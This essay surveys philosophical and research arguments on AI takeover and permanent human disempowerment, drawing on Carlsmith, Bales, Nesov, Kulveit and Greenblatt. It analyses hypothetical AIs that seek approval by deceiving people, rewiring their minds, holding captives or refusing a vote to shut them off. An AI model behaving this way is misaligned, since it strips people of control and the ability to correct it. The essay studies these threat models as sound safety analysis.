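Carlsmith (2021), in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, separates the claim that AIs seeking power in unintended ways will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity from the claim that this would be an existential catastrophe. Someone could agree that people will lose power and still deny that the future will be much worse for it.

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith uses a looser definition: an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths human civilisation could realistically take. Neither definition specifies how to measure the loss. Suppose an AI in control of everything could create a future worth 100, but has only a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. If potential means the value of the best future still possible, it is still 100. If it means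 the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability, the good future contributes only 0.0001. But the weighted average has an odd result too, because learning that the universe is much smaller than astronomers thought could then count as a catastrophe. Carlsmith leaves the problem open.

Carlsmith also considers why a future run by AIs might be good. He doubts that all sufficiently intelligent beings would arrive at the same, morally right goals, as some people expect. A machine programmed to lose at chess won't start trying to win just because it becomes more intelligent. He leaves open other possibilities, such as that the AIs in charge might be conscious and enjoy their lives, or share some human values.

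If an AI replaced people with new beings that approve of it, humanity would be disempowered, but the outcome wouldn't necessarily be an existential catastrophe. Suppose each replacement were as happy as a contented person, and the AI could support a hundred of them on what one person needs. Someone who cares only about total happiness might prefer them to us, but would still have to agree that humanity had lost all its power. Ord counts any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to as part of "humanity", so replacing people isn't automatically an existential catastrophe under his definition. It would be one if the replacements did nothing forever except read reports and approve of them, assuming that people could have made something better of the future.

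According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), survivors are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it. Depending on AI or handing over decisions for a while doesn't meet this test. Permanent disempowerment also doesn't require a single AI to rule the world. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are at our mercy even though no single human or institution rules the world.

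### Why AI power need not mean human weakness

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024) argues in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* that people don't always lose power when AIs gain it, because there are two kinds of power. One is power over people, the ability to make them do things they otherwise wouldn't. If an AI gains that illegitimately, people do lose power. The other is the power to do things, such as cure diseases or generate energy, which one party can gain without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich while her patients become healthier.

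The usual argument that AIs will seek power is that money and technology help with almost any goal. Money and technology give AIs the power to do things, but it takes a further argument to show that AIs would use this power against people or take resources that people need.

Bales distinguishes three ways in which people might lose out to AIs. AIs might dominate people, by exercising illegitimate power over them. They might incapacitate people, by making it harder to get food, form friendships or build a good life. Or they might disenfranchise humanity, leaving the species with no influence over where civilisation goes. These don't always occur together. People might have enough food and plenty of friends but no say in anything beyond their daily lives. And if a human dictator ruled the world with the help of obedient AIs, almost everyone would be powerless, but humanity wouldn't be disenfranchised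 in Bales's sense because a human would still be making the decisions.

According to Bales, AIs might want power over people either to use their labour or to stop them interfering. A weak AI couldn't get that power, and a very strong one might not want it, because it could do all the work better itself and would have nothing to fear. This part of the case for disempowerment therefore depends on AIs of middling ability, in what Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". An AI that valued people's approval would be an exception, because it would still want that approval, and so have a reason to control people, even when it no longer needed their labour or feared their resistance.

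An AI's motive also affects whether its rule counts as domination. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who has power over the players but uses it with their consent and for their good. An AI that cured diseases because it wanted to be admired would benefit people, but it would be using its power for its own benefit. Bales thinks this would still be domination, though the good it did might outweigh the harm.

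Bales concludes that the most extreme kinds of disempowerment require strong assumptions, including that AIs will be far more capable than people and will have goals with almost no limit in time or scale. An AI with modest goals would probably need modest resources and have little interest in steering civilisation. He considers the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative and the question unsettled. An AI that wants as much approval as possible for as long as possible would have an unlimited goal of this kind, unlike one that wants high scores this afternoon.

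### Comfort without the universe

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, thinks that people may well survive in comfort but lose almost all of what they could have had. He estimates that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach about 4 billion galaxies. If AIs left humanity one galaxy the size of the Milky Way and took the rest, everyone alive today could have more than ten stars, but humanity would keep only about one part in 4 billion of its possible future.

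This relies on AIs caring at least slightly about people's welfare. Nesov thinks that training on human writing might produce this, and compares it to how we would probably feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't let it die out if they could save it safely and with almost no effort. He also argues that AIs would have no reason to make the survivors miserable. Factory-farmed animals suffer because people get something useful from them, but a superintelligent AI would get nothing useful from humanity.

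That last point doesn't hold for an approval-seeking AI, because it would get its approval from people. An AI that wanted as many high scores as possible might keep people entering them, much as a farmer keeps hens for their eggs. People might therefore live better under an AI that cared slightly about their welfare than under one that strongly wanted their approval.

Nesov's outcome also requires AIs to care about people within a narrow range. One commenter pointed out that AIs that cared slightly less might let people die out, while AIs that cared slightly more might give them a real share of power. A defender of Nesov's view accepted that a very stingy AI could let everyone die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives. That might preserve what Nesov calls "the future of humanity", meaning everything that develops from our civilisation, but nobody alive today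 would survive.

Nesov argues that losing distant galaxies would matter even for people who have everything they need, because a shortage of matter would stop them from ever growing into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge and would eventually shorten their civilisation's life. Bales considers a similar case, in which people run a flourishing Earth and AIs run the rest of the galaxy. He calls these people largely disenfranchised but leaves it somewhat open whether they are disempowered. He thinks that depends partly on whether the outcome would be bad, and therefore on what the AIs did with the rest of the galaxy.

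### Six outcomes compared

The table compares the main outcomes for people now alive.

| Outcome | Are they alive? | Who decides what happens? | Do they know? | Could they reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI removes everyone | No | The AI | Nobody is left to know | No |
| The AI replaces everyone with other approvers | No | The AI | Nobody is left to know | No |
| The AI deceives people | Yes | The AI | No | Disputed |
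| The AI alters people | Disputed | Disputed | Possibly | Disputed |
| A satiated AI stays under human control | Yes | People, but perhaps very few of them | Disputed | Yes, while they could still defeat the AI |
| A helpful AI has control | Yes | Disputed | Yes, in outline | Disputed |

Captives whom an AI forces to give it high scores are a clear case of permanent disempowerment. They are alive and know what has happened, but they decide nothing and can't escape.

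Whether deceived people could regain control depends on what would happen if they found out. If they could still switch the AI off, they would lose control only for as long as the deception lasted. If the AI could deceive them again or ignore them, the loss would be permanent, even if they learned the truth every few decades.

Under a satiated AI, a few employees of one company might make the decisions. They would control both the AI's rewards and its off switch, and everyone else might have no say. That wouldn't be an AI takeover, but most people could be just as powerless as in one. It is also disputed whether people would know how secure their control was. They would still have control, but they might wrongly think it was secure, because an AI that seems content may be hiding larger ambitions.

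### Bargaining with an AI that needs approval

An AI that needs people's approval seems to leave them some bargaining power, because it would still need them after machines had taken over every job. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments have served their citizens tolerably well largely because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI labour will have a similar effect everywhere.

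Even if an AI needs people, they have leverage over it only if they can refuse to cooperate when it treats them badly. A dairy farmer needs milk, but the cows have no say in how the farmer runs the farm. One measure of people's leverage is how much approval the AI would lose if it ignored their wishes. Suppose people who can see what the AI does give it an approval score of 0.9 when it follows their wishes and 0.2 when it doesn't. Their leverage is 0.7. If the AI controls what they see, they might give it 0.85 even when it ignores their wishes, so their leverage falls to 0.05. Yes-men give it 1 either way, so their leverage is 0.

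Deceived people keep some leverage over things they can check themselves, such as food, but none over laboratories or armies they know about only from the AI's reports.

The more people whose approval the AI wants, the less leverage each of them has. An AI that adds up the approval of 8 billion people would lose almost nothing if one person withheld theirs. If it valued the approval of only twenty raters, each could threaten to withhold a twentieth of everything it wanted, which would also give the AI a strong reason to take away their ability to make the threat. People would have the most leverage before the AI controlled how their approval arose, and the AI would have a motive to end that period.

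An AI's desire for informed approval would protect people but give them no leverage, because they cannot withhold a judgement they would make only in hypothetical circumstances. How well the AI treated them would depend on its values and its estimate of what they would think in those circumstances.

### Whether altered people have survived

Greenblatt's definition of death, in Redwood Research's notes on fatalities, includes turning a person into someone very different without their informed consent, as well as any other change made without that consent that they would consider about as bad as dying. It also includes copying someone's mind into a computer without their consent, unless they would be content with it on reflection.

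Greenblatt counts a takeover as causing extinction if it leads to everyone being dead, in this broad sense, within 300 years. If an AI rewired everyone's brain to adore it, humanity could therefore count as extinct even with 8 billion people still alive and physically healthy.

That seems right if the AI has replaced everything people cared about, but smaller changes are harder to judge. Suppose the AI makes a woman unable to disapprove of it but leaves her memories, her love for her children and everything else about her unchanged. On Greenblatt's definition, she has died if she would have considered this change as bad as death. The same change might not count as death for a neighbour who would have minded it less.

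Some philosophers think a person survives as long as enough of their memories and character continue. On that view, both women have survived, though neither would have if the AI had rewritten her whole personality. Others think a person is a living human animal, so even someone with a completely new personality is still alive. Which view is right affects how many deaths a takeover causes, but not whether people have lost control.

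People altered by an AI might still hold elections, and the AI might carry out whatever they voted for. Bales observes that shaping people's beliefs and preferences is a way of exercising power over civilisation. He doesn't call it disenfranchisement, but says it raises similar issues. There is a good case for calling it disenfranchisement, because an AI that has chosen what voters want in order to keep itself in power has effectively chosen the result of the election.

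The AI could tell altered people everything and give them a button that would restore their old minds, and they might still sincerely refuse to press it. The change would be reversible in one sense, but the button isn't a realistic way to regain control if the AI has removed their wish to use it. Parents and teachers also shape what people want, so this argument needs a limit. A reasonable one is to ask whether people would have objected beforehand, and whether whoever changed them did so to stop them from resisting.

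### Whether deceived people are badly off

Suppose an AI deceives people about who is in charge but gives them health, material abundance and good company. Philosophers often divide theories of wellbeing into three kinds, which differ on whether these people's lives are going well.

Hedonists think that how good a life is for the person living it depends only on how it feels. On this view, if the deception never affects how people feel, it doesn't make their lives any worse for them.

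On desire theories, a life goes well if the person gets what they want. Suppose a manager decides which bridges to build, but the AI ignores her decisions and sends her false reports. She may get her wish to feel useful, but she doesn't get any wish to be useful, even if she retires happy. Some desire theorists count only desires about a person's own life, so even if she wants people to govern themselves, whether they do might not affect her wellbeing.

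According to objective-list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Typical lists include knowledge, friendship and achievement. Deceived people have false beliefs about something important, and the manager has achieved much less than she thinks. But deceived people can still have real friendships and real achievements, such as baking a loaf of bread or teaching a child well.

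The best-known argument against hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which he described in 1974. The machine would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in because we want to do things as well as feel as though we were doing them. Felipe De Brigard later asked people to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine. Many wanted to stay, so part of the reluctance to plug in may be attachment to the life people already have.

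Either way, people under a deceptive AI would have far fewer false beliefs about their lives than people in the tank. They would be wrong about who governed them and what their work achieved, but not about whether their children existed. They could be fairly well off on most accounts of wellbeing, though worse off than if they had the same comforts without the lie. People who had devoted their lives to politics or science would probably lose more than those who cared mainly about their families.

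Even a hedonist would have reason to worry about how long such a life would last. If the AI had a 10 per cent chance each century of switching to approvers that were easier to keep, people could expect about ten more centuries of comfort. They couldn't extend that time, because they wouldn't know about the danger and couldn't stop the AI if they did.

### Handing decisions to a helpful AI

People could also lose control without any AI seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well because they needed people to function. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of national income and pay for labour is about 60 per cent, so most economic activity is people making things for other people. If AIs did the work, people would earn less and their spending would have less influence on what companies made.

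Competition would push this further. Companies that waited for a person to check every decision would lose business to faster rivals. Governments would get most of their revenue from taxing AI profits, and could rely on automated police that followed every order. Even if governments shared the profits with everyone, citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes or their service as police.

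Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may get richer while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get basic necessities, perhaps because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment can lead to absolute disempowerment, because people who have lost their influence can't easily stop AI businesses from outbidding them. Because this could happen even if every AI did exactly what its user asked, Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AIs isn't enough. Their argument is about incentives and doesn't establish how quickly people would lose influence or whether they would act in time. The remedies they suggest include AI delegates that would represent people's interests.

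An AI that wanted approval might speed this up. People like being spared tedious decisions, and few enjoy being told to practise skills they no longer need. An AI that wanted to please them today would take on whatever they were happy to hand over, but one that wanted their informed approval might insist that they keep in practice.

A helpful AI that already had complete control would have no competitors, so it wouldn't have to neglect people to keep up. Whether people were still in charge would depend on what it did when they disagreed with it. They would be in charge if it would comply with a vote by almost everyone to switch it off and run things themselves, even if they never held that vote. But if it would refuse because it thought they would be worse off, they would have lost control, however well it looked after them.

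Writers disagree about whether an AI's reliable help could be enough to keep people from being disempowered. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) proposes that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. But Bales cites philosophers who think one party can dominate another just by being able to control it, even if it never does. By that standard, an AI that people couldn't stop would dominate them, however kind it was. The paper's looser standard is reasonable if laws, rival AIs or some other safeguard would keep the AI helpful. If people depend only on the AI's goodwill, they have what they want but don't control whether they keep it.

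People might also lose the ability to take back control through lack of practice. After three generations, perhaps nobody would know how to run a power grid, and switching the AI off would cause a famine. If they could relearn the work in twenty years with the AI's help, they would be dependent but not permanently disempowered. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to an AI doesn't in itself disempower an individual, but it can if it leads to a distorted view of reality or to value judgements that aren't really their own.

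People might also never want control back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of theories of gradual disempowerment, describes one such theory in which AIs come to run society and people don't challenge them. People who could successfully challenge the AIs but were content not to would still have a kind of control. But if the AIs had made sure that nobody would want to challenge them, the case would be much closer to that of altered people.

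Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AIs may eventually be right, especially if they are conscious and cooperative, but that people should choose it deliberately and understand what they are doing. His argument is about disempowerment that nobody intended. However, even if one generation made a free and informed choice to hand over power permanently, later generations would be disempowered without having agreed to it.

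### Comfortable dependence and oppression

Critics object that "disempowerment" covers very different futures. In one, people receive less than 1 per cent of the world's income but live very well, and AIs treat them decently. In another, they are poor and oppressed. An argument might show only that people will lose relative power, while its readers imagine something much crueller.

A historical example supports the objection. England's landed aristocracy lost much of its power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, but many aristocrats remained comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues cite the same example as a warning that owning a great deal of property doesn't preserve power when an economy is changing fast. The example supports both points, but it is less reassuring about AI, because the aristocrats' new rivals were people who also needed food, air and a habitable climate.

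A small share of income doesn't amount to disempowerment by itself. If the world economy grew a thousandfold and people received 1 per cent of it, they would have ten times the world's total income today. If they also had secure property and could vote out their government, they would have lost relative economic power but not control over their lives.

To meet the objection, anyone making a claim about disempowerment has to specify who would lose power, what those people could no longer decide and whether they could ever regain it. The person making the claim should state separately how well those people would live and whether they agreed to the change. For example, someone might claim that by 2100 no majority, however large, will be able to change the laws it lives under, and that no later generation will be able to either, though almost everyone will be well fed. That describes permanent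 disempowerment without suggesting cruelty. Whether it would be an existential catastrophe depends on how good the future would otherwise have been.

### Which claims need extinction

Soares and Yudkowsky's claim that everyone would die is true only if humans go extinct or come very close to it. Any reason to think AIs would keep people alive counts directly against that claim, and a desire for human approval could be such a reason. But that desire doesn't refute Cotra's claim that training on human feedback would probably lead to a takeover, because an AI can seize power and let everyone live.

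Carlsmith's claim about disempowerment requires only that people permanently lose power. He also claims that this would be an existential catastrophe, which requires the future to be far less valuable than it could have been, but doesn't require anyone to die or even be unhappy. Nesov, for example, expects people to live comfortably but still thinks they would lose nearly everything. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only a gradual and irreversible loss of influence, though they think extinction could plausibly follow.

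The difference between extinction and disempowerment affects how to read forecasts. Greenblatt estimates about a 25 per cent chance of extinction after a takeover. That leaves about a 75 per cent chance that some people survive, but he expects the survivors to be disempowered too.
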